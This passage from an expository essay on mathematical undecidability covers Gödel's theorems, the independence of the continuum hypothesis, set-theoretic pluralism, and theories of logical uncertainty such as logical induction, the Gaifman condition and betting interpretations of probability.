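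In Peano arithmetic (PA), induction applies only to properties that the language of arithmetic can express. But someone who accepts induction would presumably apply it to any property of numbers they understood. If they come to understand "true sentence of arithmetic" and its basic rules, they can use induction to show that every theorem of PA is true, and therefore that PA is consistent. PA cannot express this concept of truth, so it cannot carry out the argument. The person has gone beyond PA without adopting a new principle of reasoning. Whether a computer could also follow every such extension depends on where the new concepts come from, which Gödel's argument does not address.

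### If the reasoner is a program

A computer program that accepts only truths will miss some truths about numbers. A person or another program might still have good reason to believe a truth that the first program misses. Such a truth is absolutely unprovable only if no justified axioms, including those the first program doesn't accept, would settle it.

The conclusion is much stronger if the idealised mathematician is equivalent to a program. In that case, from some number of states onwards, nobody could ever prove any value of the Busy Beaver function S(n). If people could, in principle, prove its value for infinitely many n, a computer equivalent to the idealised mathematician could list these values and use them to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If Gödel was right, there is no such point, but there is also no fixed method for finding the proofs.

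A program may be able to print its own code and so identify itself exactly. It still couldn't prove that everything it accepts is true, because this would imply its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says it can't prove if it is consistent and can do enough arithmetic. Gödel noted that if the mind is a machine, it would be unable to understand its own workings completely, and might mistake this inability for a lack of limits.

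Nobody could show that a particular Π₁ sentence is absolutely undecidable. Suppose someone had a convincing argument that no justified axioms could prove or refute Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture were false, a finite calculation would refute it, so the argument would show that the conjecture is true. It would then be a justified proof of the conjecture, contradicting its own conclusion. At most, we could learn that some Π₁ sentences are absolutely undecidable without being able to identify one. The pessimistic view is therefore hard to confirm by example. A good new axiom that settles a question supports the optimistic view, but no number of such successes would show that every question can be settled.

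### The continuum hypothesis

The best-known test of these views comes from set theory. Two infinite sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. Georg Cantor proved in the 1870s that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. His continuum hypothesis, or CH, is that no set of real numbers has a size in between.

Gödel showed in the late 1930s that ZFC, if consistent, cannot refute CH. He built a universe of sets in stages, allowing at each stage only sets that a formula could define from what was already there. The axioms of ZFC are true in this restricted universe, and so is CH. If ZFC refuted CH, CH would also be false there, which is impossible.

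In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove CH either. He enlarged the universe instead of restricting it, starting with a model of ZFC (a structure in which all its axioms are true) and adding a huge number of new real numbers. He specified these numbers only through finite pieces of information about their digits, which let him ensure that the axioms stayed true and that different infinite sizes remained different. The enlarged model has so many real numbers that there is a size between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers, so CH is false in it. Mathematicians call this method forcing.

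Together, the two proofs show that CH is independent of ZFC. A similar result about Goldbach's conjecture would show that the conjecture is true, because a finite calculation could reveal any counterexample. No finite calculation could reveal a counterexample to CH, so the proofs don't tell us whether it is true.

Adopting the axiom that the only sets are those in Gödel's restricted universe would settle CH by making it true. But most set theorists find this axiom too restrictive. For example, Dana Scott showed in 1961 that it rules out measurable cardinals, a type of very large infinite set. Gödel himself came to favour axioms that add sets. Feferman recounts in *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?* (1999) that in 1947 Gödel began calling for new axioms to settle CH, and mainly suggested looking for "schemes of higher infinity".

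### Why large cardinals are not enough

Under large-cardinal axioms, there are infinite sizes with properties so strong that ZFC cannot prove they exist. The simplest of these axioms is enough to prove that ZFC is consistent. Stronger ones settle the projective measure problem, which is about whether fairly simple sets of real numbers all have a well-defined length. Walsh lists this problem and CH among the central questions that ZFC leaves open.

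But in 1967 Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed that the existence of a measurable cardinal does not settle CH. Starting from a model of ZFC with a measurable cardinal, we can use forcing to make CH false by adding new real numbers, or true by adding a one-to-one pairing between the real numbers and a smaller infinite set. Lévy and Solovay proved that the cardinal stays measurable because both changes are small compared with it. So if the axiom that a measurable cardinal exists is consistent with ZFC, it is consistent with both CH and its negation. The same argument works for the other standard large-cardinal axioms.

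The set theorist Hugh Woodin has looked for axioms of a different kind. Around 2000 he argued that CH is probably false. He wanted a theory that forcing could not change, covering the real numbers and certain sets of them, and found an axiom that gave such a theory and made CH false. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler published a proof that this axiom follows from a strong version of Martin's maximum, an axiom other set theorists had developed for different reasons. This was good evidence that the two axioms belong to one coherent account of sets.

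By then, Woodin himself was working on a theory of sets in which CH is true. He proposed that there might be a universe, which he called Ultimate L, that is as orderly as Gödel's restricted one but can contain all the large cardinals. The axiom that all sets belong to this universe implies CH, but his case for the axiom depended on a conjecture he had not proved.

This history is encouraging in one way, because people have found reasons for and against CH that go well beyond personal taste. But the same person found serious reasons on both sides. The search for new axioms has so far clarified the choice but has not led to agreement.

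### One universe of sets or many

In 2012 the set theorist Joel David Hamkins argued that there are many universes of sets, none of which is the real one. CH is true in some and false in others, and mathematicians can move from one kind to the other by forcing. Hamkins thinks knowing this settles the question, and that it is a mistake to look for one right answer. He also thinks nobody will ever find an obviously true axiom that decides CH. Set theorists have worked in both kinds of universe for decades and know that both are reasonable places to do mathematics. If an axiom ruled out one kind, they would stop finding it obvious.

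This last argument seems too strong. People can become familiar with a consistent theory and still have good reason to think it false. PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" has models that logicians understand quite well, but almost nobody thinks this makes the consistency of PA a matter of choice. Hamkins needs to show that the various universes of sets are equally legitimate, and describing them isn't enough to show that.

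Feferman also doubted that CH is a definite question, but his argument didn't depend on there being many universes of sets. CH is about all possible sets of real numbers, including those that no rule could define. Feferman thought that the idea of such an arbitrary set is inherently vague, and that any attempt to make it precise would replace it with a different idea.

Feferman also proposed a way to examine this doubt with logic. In classical logic, "CH is true or CH is false" is a theorem. Feferman suggested a weaker theory that assumes "S or not S" only when S is about a definite collection. It treats the natural numbers and the real numbers as definite, but not the collection of all sets of real numbers. He conjectured that this theory could not prove "CH or not CH", and Michael Rathjen later proved the conjecture. The result shows that Feferman's position is coherent and that it treats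 CH differently from ordinary arithmetic. But it won't convince someone who thinks that all sets of real numbers form a definite collection, because the theory leaves that assumption out.

### What logicians make of it

In interviews with Wolchover in 2026, logicians and philosophers drew quite different conclusions from these results. Rachael Alvir thinks CH provides very little evidence that some questions are absolutely undecidable. It is one statement that nobody has settled yet, and mathematicians often solve problems with radically new techniques. They might find a single new axiom, an infinite family of axioms, or a different kind of logic.

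Panu Raatikainen puts more weight on the uncertainty that comes with going beyond current methods. He thinks mathematical truths vary in how certain they are, from facts that nobody doubts to "increasingly uncertain hypotheses". On this view, a new axiom could settle a question and still leave people unsure of the answer, because they would be unsure of the axiom.

Jouko Väänänen is the least hopeful of the three. He compares incompleteness to a lump "which can be pushed from place to place but it will never disappear". He thinks there is always a trade-off between how much a logic can express and how well people can prove things in it.

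This is a problem for Alvir's suggestion of changing the logic. Second-order logic, which allows statements about all sets of objects, can describe the natural numbers completely. It can also express CH so that it has the same truth value in every model, if "all sets" has a definite meaning. But no computer could list all the valid sentences of second-order logic. Another option is to allow infinitely long proofs. A proof could then verify Goldbach's conjecture for 4, 6, 8 and so on, and after infinitely many steps conclude that it holds for every even number above 2. With this rule, every arithmetical truth has a proof, but nobody could finish reading most of these proofs.

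Alvir and Väänänen could both be right if every question has an answer in some acceptable system, but each system leaves some questions open. Gödel hoped for something like this. The incompleteness theorems allow it but give no reason to expect it.

### Whether the doubt extends to arithmetic

Even if CH has no truth value, Goldbach's conjecture could still have one, and S(748) could still have a definite value. Gödel's and Cohen's constructions change which sets there are but leave the natural numbers unchanged. So if ZFC proves a sentence of arithmetic with either CH or its negation added, ZFC also proves it alone.

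So far, stronger axioms have not led to disagreements about numbers, which would be more serious than disagreements about sets. Walsh discusses an observation by the set theorist John Steel about the theories that people have developed for good mathematical reasons. Many of these theories contradict each other about sets, but given any two of them, one proves everything about numbers that the other does, and perhaps more. We would expect this if they were all describing the same numbers.

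Theories that disagree about arithmetic are easy to construct, such as PA with "PA is consistent" and PA with "PA is inconsistent". Steel's observation is only about natural theories, and Walsh stresses that nobody has a precise definition of "natural". The pattern could be an illusion caused by having too few examples. Even if natural theories do agree on the questions they both settle, that doesn't show that they will eventually settle every question.

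Some people think that even statements about numbers can lack a definite truth value. Hamkins thinks each universe of sets has its own natural numbers, which may include extra, infinitely large ones when viewed from another universe. Landsman and Singh (2025), in *Is mathematics like a game?*, compare mathematics to a family of games with rules, such as chess. They think a theorem is correct because people reached it by following the rules, and that it isn't true in any further sense. An arithmetical sentence independent of the rules would then be neither true nor false until somebody chose a game that settled it.

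The logician Torkel Franzén took the opposite view. He wrote that calling the twin prime conjecture true just means that there are infinitely many primes p such that p + 2 is also prime. This requires no special theory of mathematical reality, and whether anybody can prove the conjecture is a separate question.

It is hard to accept facts about what formal rules can prove without also accepting facts about arithmetic. Landsman and Singh accept that it is a matter of fact whether a sentence is a theorem of a given system. The weak system Q refutes every false Π₁ sentence. Goldbach's conjecture is a Π₁ sentence, so if Q is sound, the conjecture is true exactly if Q does not refute it. So if there is a fact about whether Q refutes the conjecture, there is also a fact about whether it is true. To avoid this conclusion, a pluralist would have to say that it is a fact that a proof exists when somebody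 could produce one, but that there may be no fact when no proof exists.

The twin prime conjecture is a little harder, because it isn't equivalent to the absence of a refutation in Q. But it is still equivalent to a claim about proofs: for every number n, Q proves that there is a pair of twin primes above n. A pluralist could accept that each of these sentences has a definite answer about whether Q proves it, but deny that there is a definite answer about whether Q proves them all. The boundary between questions with and without definite answers would then fall inside arithmetic, between Π₁ and Π₂ sentences, whereas Feferman put it between numbers and arbitrary sets.

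## What probabilities converge to when proof search never ends

We can ask what a reasoner would believe about a sentence of arithmetic after searching for proofs forever, whether or not every such sentence has a definite answer. If uncertainty comes only from limited computing power, the reasoner's probabilities should all converge to 0 or 1. Any permanent doubt should appear as a limit strictly between the two.

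A crude reasoner could give every sentence a probability of 50%, list the theorems of PA, and change a probability to 100% or 0% whenever it found a proof or refutation. In the limit, it would be right about everything PA proves or refutes. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) point out in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* that this part is easy, so the only difficulty is choosing probabilities for the independent sentences.

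The crude reasoner can't consistently leave every independent sentence at 50%, because some of these sentences are logically related. Suppose PA leaves open all four combinations of two sentences A and B. Then "A and B", "A and not B" and "not A" are also independent. Exactly one of them is true, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but the crude reasoner's add up to 150%.

Coherent probabilities avoid this. They assign 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable sentence, and the probability of A always equals that of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". A complete, consistent theory extending PA contains exactly one of each arithmetic sentence and its negation. Coherent probabilities spread a total weight of 1 over these theories, and the probability of a sentence is the weight of the theories that contain it. Some of the theories contain "PA is consistent" and others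 contain "PA is inconsistent".

### Building a theory at random

In 2012 Abram Demski proposed a way to choose the weights. His procedure draws sentences at random, with every sentence having some chance of being drawn. It keeps a sentence if it is consistent with PA and everything kept so far, and discards it otherwise. After infinitely many draws, the kept sentences form a complete theory. Demski's probability for a sentence is the chance that it ends up in that theory. Any sentence that PA doesn't refute has a positive probability, because it might be drawn first.

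No computer can run this procedure exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. But a computer can search longer and longer for a contradiction, treating the set as consistent until it finds one. Each verdict changes at most once, so the estimated probabilities converge. *Asymptotic logical uncertainty: a modification to the Demski prior* therefore calls the assignment computably approximable, and describes a variant that draws random programs instead of sentences.

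Convergence is a weak requirement, since the estimates can be poor for as long as the computer runs. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and their co-authors proposed a test for this, using a sequence of numbers that starts with 3³ = 27 and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third number is a tower of 3s more than seven trillion high, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. Powers of 3 start with a 1 about 30.1% of the time, so a reasoner who has to answer quickly should give "the first digit is 1" a probability of about 30.1%. The crude reasoner would say 50%, even though it behaves perfectly in the limit.

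### Why learning theorems can go wrong

Probabilities may never converge if we start with a prior and update it with Bayes's rule whenever a new theorem appears, even though this approach seems natural.

Suppose a reasoner gives A and B probabilities of 50% each and treats them as unrelated, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. A proof that A implies B rules out "A and not B". The other three combinations then have a probability of 1/3 each, so A falls to 1/3 and B rises to 2/3. Further proofs that A implies nine more unrelated sentences like B lower the probability of A to 1/1,025. Proofs that many unrelated sentences imply A raise its probability instead.

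*All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses a more careful version of this idea to show that someone who chooses which theorems to prove can push a probability up or down as far as they like, even if all the theorems are true. The Banach–Tarski paradox may be a real case. It is the theorem that, given the axiom of choice, a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size as the original. Learning this may lower a person's confidence in the axiom.

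*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids the problem. It draws random sentences much as Demski's does, but models them as a series of announcements. A reasoner who hears a theorem updates on the theorem and on the fact that somebody announced it. The probabilities converge to a coherent distribution whatever order the theorems come in.

### A market in sentences

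In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues took a different approach, which has become the best-known theory of logical uncertainty. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still presents it as a way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

A slow process lists theorems over time. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Each day, the reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%.

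Traders are programs that place orders at these prices. On day n, a trader can use the whole price history, but its running time must be polynomial in n. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. Once the theorem is on the list, each share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day. It risks only the limited sum it spent before then.

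A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a share of "PA is consistent" costs 20 cents and a share of "PA is inconsistent" costs 30 cents. Buying ten shares of each costs $5 in total. One of the two sentences must be true, so the shares are worth $10 together.

To cover such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings each day under every assignment of true or false to sentences that agrees with the theorems listed so far and obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such assignments, never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

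This criterion is a weaker version of the old rule against odds that allow a guaranteed loss. It rules out only the mistakes that an efficient program could keep profiting from.

### Finding prices that nobody can exploit

Some sentences refer to their own prices, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". At 49 cents this sentence is true and underpriced, and at 51 cents it is false and worthless. A trader that could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 cents must do neither at some price in between.

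With a single trader and a single sentence, the market can set a price at which the trader cannot profit. If the trader would buy at every price, the market can charge $1, because a share bought for $1 can never bring a profit. If the trader would sell at every price, the market can set the price at $0. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once. A computer can find suitable prices only approximately, but it can make the errors shrink fast enough that their total over all days stays small.

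The algorithm lists all efficient traders and considers more of them each day. It limits how much each can lose, gives later ones less weight, and combines their orders into those of one giant trader. It then sets prices at which the giant trader can gain almost nothing. If any trader on the list could make unlimited profits, those profits would eventually outweigh the limited losses of all the others, and the giant trader would make unlimited profits too. The prices prevent this, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

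The algorithm is computable but extremely slow. It also makes no attempt to decide which questions are worth thinking about.

### Where the prices settle

A logical inductor's price for every sentence converges. Suppose the price of the twin prime conjecture kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy one share each time the price fell below 40 cents and sell it once the price rose above 60. The trader would gain at least 20 cents each time and never have more than 40 cents at risk, so it would exploit the market. (Actual traders need a slightly smoother version of this strategy.) Therefore, no ordering of the theorems can keep a logical inductor's prices swinging forever.

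The limits are also coherent. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain about 5 cents every day by buying shares. If a refuted sentence's price stayed above zero, a trader could profit in the same way by selling shares. If the prices of two mutually exclusive sentences didn't add up to the price of their disjunction, a trader could buy whichever was cheaper, the pair or the disjunction, and sell the other.

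The probability of a sentence independent of PA converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Its price can't fall to zero because a trader with $1 could then exploit the market. The trader could buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than $1 in total. If the price went to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, and because PA never refutes the sentence, it would always remain possible that each share is worth $1. The same argument applied to the negation shows that the price can't rise to $1.

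These profits exist only in some of the possible markings. No proof ever settles the trader's bet, so it is not obvious what such a price means, but the theorem doesn't depend on anyone being paid.

There is also a limit on how extreme the price can be. Let κ(S) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence S, with a technical condition on how programs end. For each logical inductor there is a constant C above zero such that, for every independent sentence S, the limiting probability P(S) satisfies

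C × 2^(−κ(S)) ≤ P(S) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(S)).

For a sentence that takes 100 bits to print, this only keeps the probability at least C/2¹⁰⁰ away from 0 and 1. Demski's prior has a similar feature, because the chance of drawing a sentence first can depend on how simple the sentence is.

A reasoner could give each axiom in an infinite list a positive probability but give zero to all of them being true together, just as infinitely many independent fair coin tosses have zero probability of all landing heads. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor avoids this for any list of sentences that a computer can produce, if the whole list is consistent with the theory. If PA is sound, a logical inductor based on PA therefore gives a positive probability to "PA is consistent", "PA with that axiom is consistent" and all the later statements in that sequence being true together. Anyone who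 comes to accept these statements can condition on them, and the resulting probabilities are those of a logical inductor for the stronger system.

### The odd case of S(748)

The Busy Beaver number S(748) looked like a good candidate for permanent uncertainty, because ZF can refute every wrong value but can't prove the right one, b. In a market based on ZF, the price of "S(748) = k" goes to zero for every k other than b. If ZF proves nothing false about numbers, it doesn't refute "S(748) = b", so the price of that sentence doesn't go to zero.

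In the limit, then, only the right value has a positive probability, although ZF never proves that it is right. We could also find this value without a proof by running all 748-state machines in parallel and writing down the longest run that has ended so far. Eventually we would write down b and never need to change it, but we would not know that we had reached it, because another machine might still halt.

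So an endless search can arrive at an answer without anyone ever having a good reason to stop. This neither clearly removes the uncertainty nor clearly leaves it in place. Because "S(748) = b" is independent of ZF, its market price stays below $1 even in the limit, and some of the remaining probability is not assigned to any ordinary number.

### What the market makes of PA's consistency

The same thing happens with PA's consistency, where the reason is easier to see. If PA is sound, it can neither prove nor disprove "PA is consistent", so a market based on PA never rules out a contradiction, and the sentence's limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1.

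But the inductor does learn not to expect a proof of a contradiction within any particular length. Con(n) is the statement that no proof in PA of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any computable function f, such as 2^(2ⁿ), the price of Con(f(n)) on day n approaches $1 as n grows. On day 100, this sentence covers all proofs of up to 2^(2¹⁰⁰) symbols, far more than the process that lists theorems could have checked by then.

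This follows from a more general result about sentences that are easy to write down but hard to prove. Suppose an efficient program prints a new theorem each day. If the day's theorem were priced below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, gain at least 5 cents, and start again. The prices must therefore rise towards $1, however long the proofs are. The result applies here because each Con(f(n)) is a theorem of PA and is quick to write down.

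This is not impressive on its own, because a reasoner who assumed every system was consistent until somebody found a contradiction would do just as well. But that reasoner would trust inconsistent systems until their contradictions turned up. If an efficient program prints descriptions of inconsistent systems, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the nth system is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, even if the contradictions take far longer to find.

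Suppose the probability of "PA is inconsistent" converges to 10%. For any number k, however large, PA refutes "PA has a contradiction of at most k symbols", so the probability of that sentence converges to zero. The 10% therefore belongs to complete theories that contain "PA is inconsistent" and are true only in structures with extra, infinitely large numbers. In those structures, one of the extra numbers counts as a proof of "0 = 1". The axioms of PA cannot exclude such structures, so no theorem on the list rules them out.

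Garrabrant and colleagues regard this uncertainty as useful because the market can be extended with any axiom consistent with PA. But someone who uses "number" to mean only 0, 1, 2 and so on has good reason to think that the market's uncertainty is about something else. PA is consistent if there is no proof of a contradiction whose length in symbols is one of those numbers.

### The Gaifman condition

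In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman stated a condition that expresses this objection. If F is a property of numbers, then

P(every number has F) = the limit of P(0, 1, ..., n all have F) as n grows.

Under the condition, a general claim about numbers has no content beyond its cases. Every Con(n) has probability 1, so PA's consistency also has probability 1.

The condition is appealing outside mathematics too. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, discuss it as part of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's plan for a logic of scientific evidence. If we can list all swans one by one, then "all swans are white" means that each swan on the list is white. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition follows if every possible situation contains exactly the objects on a fixed list. Putnam also wanted a machine to be able to compute the probabilities, and this requirement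 causes problems.

Together with PA and the other rules of coherence, the Gaifman condition gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0, which Mercier and colleagues state as a theorem. PA proves every true Σ₁ sentence, so those get probability 1. If a Π₁ sentence is true, PA proves each case, and the condition then gives the sentence probability 1. If it is false, PA refutes it, so it gets probability 0. If the twin prime conjecture is true, each case (a twin pair above n) is a true Σ₁ sentence with probability 1, so the conjecture gets probability 1. If it is false, one of the cases is false and has probability 0, so the conjecture gets probability 0. The same reasoning works for sentences with longer alternations of "every" and "some".

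No computer can approximate these probabilities, even with unlimited time. If one could, the language of arithmetic could express "the computer's estimates for a given sentence converge to 1", because that is a claim about a computation. Arithmetic could then define its own truth. Tarski showed that it can't, because one could use the definition to write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true".

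Marcus Hutter and his co-authors constructed priors that meet the condition in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012; journal version 2013). They were interested in sentences where neither the sentence nor its negation follows from the theory, and they used a richer logic than PA's, in which functions can take other functions as arguments. They wanted general claims to become certain in the limit as their cases are confirmed, without giving probability zero to claims that might be true. One can build such a prior by choosing a suitable structure for each claim that has one and giving every chosen structure some weight. But adding up the right weights requires knowing which sentences are true in each structure. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result desirable but note that it has no computable approximation, a finding they credit to Will Sawin and Demski.

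### The price of certainty about Π₁ sentences

A reasoner might satisfy part of the Gaifman condition by becoming certain of every true Π₁ sentence, such as "PA is consistent", while keeping some doubt about more complicated ones. According to MIRI, Sawin and Demski proved at a July 2013 workshop that if such a reasoner also has some plausible coherence properties, its limiting probabilities for some short, true Π₂ sentences will be arbitrarily low. MIRI released their report on the result in December 2014.

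A self-referential sentence shows why. Suppose a computable process gives each sentence an estimated probability on each day, and the estimates converge. Suppose also that they converge to 1 for every true Π₁ sentence, and that the limiting probabilities of two sentences that contradict each other never add up to more than 1. Gödel's method lets us write a sentence S that says:

"For every day m, there is a later day on which the estimate for S is below 1%."

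This is a Π₂ sentence, because anyone can check the estimate for a particular day by running the process.

Suppose S is false. Then after some day m, the estimate for S is always at least 1%. The sentence "after day m, the estimate for S is always at least 1%" is a true Π₁ sentence, so its probability converges to 1. Because it contradicts S, the probability of S must converge to 0, which is impossible if the estimate stays at or above 1%. S is therefore true, so its estimate falls below 1% infinitely often. Since the estimates converge, their limit is at most 1%.

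The argument does not depend on the 1% threshold, and a much smaller one makes the sentence only slightly longer. We can even let the threshold shrink by having the sentence say that for every m there is a later day on which the process gives it a probability below 1/m. The same reasoning shows that this sentence is true and that its probability converges to zero.

One simple process that fits the assumptions accepts every Π₁ sentence until a counterexample turns up and gives every other sentence a probability of zero. This process would be right about PA's consistency but would reject the twin prime conjecture whether or not it was true. By the theorem, more sophisticated processes can't completely avoid this kind of mistake.

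Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable process can converge to fully coherent probabilities and also become certain of every true Π₁ sentence. If one did, a computer could use its probabilities to approximate, in the limit, a complete theory containing PA and every true Π₁ sentence. A version of Rosser's argument, adapted to processes that may change their answers, shows that no computer can do this.

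The theorem doesn't rule out logical inductors, because their probabilities for some true Π₁ sentences don't converge to 1. So a logical inductor's limiting probability for PA's consistency isn't below 1 merely because its rules were badly chosen. Using ZFC as the source of theorems would raise that limit to 1, since ZFC proves PA consistent, but the limiting probability for ZFC's consistency would then be below 1. Any computable process with coherent limits will assign some true Π₁ sentence a limiting probability below 1, possibly 0.

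This argument for permanent uncertainty depends on what the reasoner can do. If "unlimited time" means running a computable process forever and taking the limit, some doubt or error about arithmetic will remain. If it means checking infinitely many cases and then moving on, as the Gaifman condition requires, no doubt will remain, but no computer can do that, however fast it is.

### Two objections from Mennen

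Mennen would reserve the term "logical uncertainty" for resolvable sentences, and he doubts that we can learn much about unresolvable ones from logical induction. He also thinks its guarantees are useless in practice because they give no computable bound on how long convergence takes.

The second complaint is right about the guarantees. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if we change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. A market could price every sentence at zero for the first googol days and still meet the logical induction criterion. Someone looking at its prices during that time would learn nothing from the theorems about its limits.

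Any other method of assigning coherent probabilities to PA would have the same weakness as logical induction. Suppose we could calculate such probabilities to any accuracy. We could then go through all sentences one by one, adding either the sentence or its negation to a list so that the sentences on the list always had a positive joint probability. At each step at least one choice would work, and a good enough estimate would let us find it. The list would be a complete, consistent extension of PA that a computer could produce, but by Rosser's theorem no such extension exists.

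So if a computable process converges to coherent probabilities, its error has no computable bound. Mercier and colleagues, who prove this, conclude that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". They contrast this with statistics, where scientists also rely on long-run results but usually know how quickly the error shrinks as they collect more data.

Mennen accepts that nothing better is possible for sentences in general, but he hopes for useful bounds for resolvable ones. He suggests opening the market for a sentence only after a proof that it is resolvable. He admits that this change alone improves nothing, but it would remove an obstacle, because the argument from Rosser's theorem needs probabilities for every sentence. For a program known to stop within a million steps, we also know the most time it will take to remove the doubt.

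The lack of a convergence rate matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use logical induction, but much less to the question of whether doubt would remain after unlimited time. Mennen's other complaint is more relevant to that question. He says the criterion implies nothing about what the probability of an undecidable sentence converges to, except that it isn't 0 or 1.

This is slightly too harsh, because the probabilities of independent sentences also have to fit together. If PA proves that A implies B, the limit for A can't be higher than the limit for B, even if both are independent. The bound based on complexity and the positive probability for whole lists of axioms constrain the limits further. But Mennen is right that these constraints leave the limit for a single sentence almost entirely open. The theorems don't determine whether the limit for PA's consistency should be 1% or 99%,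 though most mathematicians would find 1% absurd.

He also points out that the limiting probabilities can't reflect an important kind of evidence. People are more confident of Goldbach's conjecture because computers have checked it for a huge number of cases. But each true case is a theorem of PA, so its limiting probability is 1 and, like the old evidence about Mercury's orbit, it can't support anything. Before the limit, checked cases may well affect the market's prices. If the conjecture were independent of PA, however, it would be true, and its limiting probability would be below 1 even though every case had a limiting probability of 1.

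A logical inductor gets all its evidence from the theorems of one formal system. Mathematicians have other reasons for believing that PA is consistent, including their understanding of what its axioms mean. A logical inductor can use such a reason only after somebody expresses it as an axiom and adds it to the system. Even endless computing with PA's theorems therefore leaves the inductor uncertain whether PA is consistent, but a person who understands why the axioms are true need not share that uncertainty.

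## What a probability means when no proof can ever settle it

In betting terms, a probability of 70% means that 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket worth $1 if the sentence is true. But the bet needs a rule for when the ticket pays. If it pays when PA proves the sentence, a ticket on a sentence independent of PA will never pay, and neither will a ticket on its negation. A logical inductor still assigns prices to both. A price of 70 cents might represent a belief that the sentence is true or a forecast that someone will prove it, or it might have no meaning.

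### De Finetti and the digits of pi

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who did much to explain probabilities as betting prices, thought people could also bet on mathematics. The blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* reproduces a 1974 passage in which he treats the digits of pi like anything else a person doesn't know. To him, only "the extent of our own knowledge and ignorance" mattered, even if the answer was already fixed or known to others.

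The post also describes a 2018 study by Gronau and Wagenmakers, who used the first 100 million digits of pi to measure the evidence that all ten digits occur equally often. Because this claim is about the long run, a calculation could not settle a bet on it the way it could settle a bet on a single digit.

De Finetti's formal theory allows less uncertainty about the digits of pi than he did. To use it, a person lists the possibilities and prices each ticket by what it would pay in each one. A digit of pi is the same in every possibility, so the theory requires logical omniscience. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that a person who had to bet on a remote digit could obey the theory only by calculating the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

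Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane took up this complaint in 2012. They preferred to keep the theory strict and measure how far a person falls short of it, by comparing the certain loss with the stakes. Someone who pays 50 cents for a ticket on the wrong parity is certain to lose 50 cents, even if neither buyer nor seller knows it. On this approach, doubt about a digit does differ from doubt about a coin toss, because a probability of 50% for heads breaks no rule.

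Whether 70% is acceptable for an independent sentence depends on the list of possibilities. If the list contains every complete theory that extends PA, 70% is acceptable, because the sentence is true in some of them and false in others. If it contains only the ways that the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on could really be, it has a single entry, and 70% breaks the rules just as it would for a digit. But the person could never discover their loss by calculating in PA.

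Gaifman proposed a weaker standard in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources. A person works with a finite collection of sentences, and the laws of probability apply only to the logical relations that they can prove within that collection. Suppose A implies B, but every proof needs a lemma that the person has never considered. They may then give A a probability of 60% and B 40%. Once they add the lemma and the rest of the proof to the collection, they can no longer give A a higher probability than B.

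By Gaifman's standard, a person can reasonably doubt both a digit of pi and an independent sentence, but it is unclear what would make them right or wrong about the independent sentence.

### A market that pays only for proofs

*Should prices sum to $1 for undecidable sentences?* (DaemonicSigil, 2026) describes a market whose prices have a clear meaning. Each ticket has a mathematical sentence written on it, and anyone who can prove the sentence can redeem the ticket for $1. The price reflects how likely people think it is that someone will find a proof. Selling tickets for less than $1 puts a bounty on the theorem, because anyone who can prove it can buy the tickets and redeem them at a profit.

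Traders who can prove that A implies B may also swap a ticket on B for a ticket on A. This lets people combine parts of a proof, even though the new ticket can't be worth more than the old one. Suppose Bob can prove that A implies B, and Alice can prove A. Bob buys a ticket on B for 60 cents, swaps it for a ticket on A, and sells that to Alice for 80 cents, who redeems it for $1. Each of them gains 20 cents, although neither could have proved B alone.

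Rosser's sentence R is true only if his program prints "true". If PA is consistent, the program prints nothing, so R is false, but PA proves neither R nor "not R". As transhumanist_atom_understander explains, PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent" can prove that neither sentence has a proof in PA. If tickets on R and "not R" pay only for PA proofs, a trader who accepts that axiom should pay nothing for either ticket, so the two prices should sum to $0.

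The prices can also sum to less than $1 when nobody knows whether a sentence is independent. Suppose traders think there is a 60% chance that someone will prove the twin prime conjecture and a 10% chance that someone will refute it. Ignoring the cost of waiting, the tickets should cost 60 cents and 10 cents, with the missing 30 cents reflecting the chance that neither happens. The traders could set these prices and still be 95% sure that the conjecture is true.

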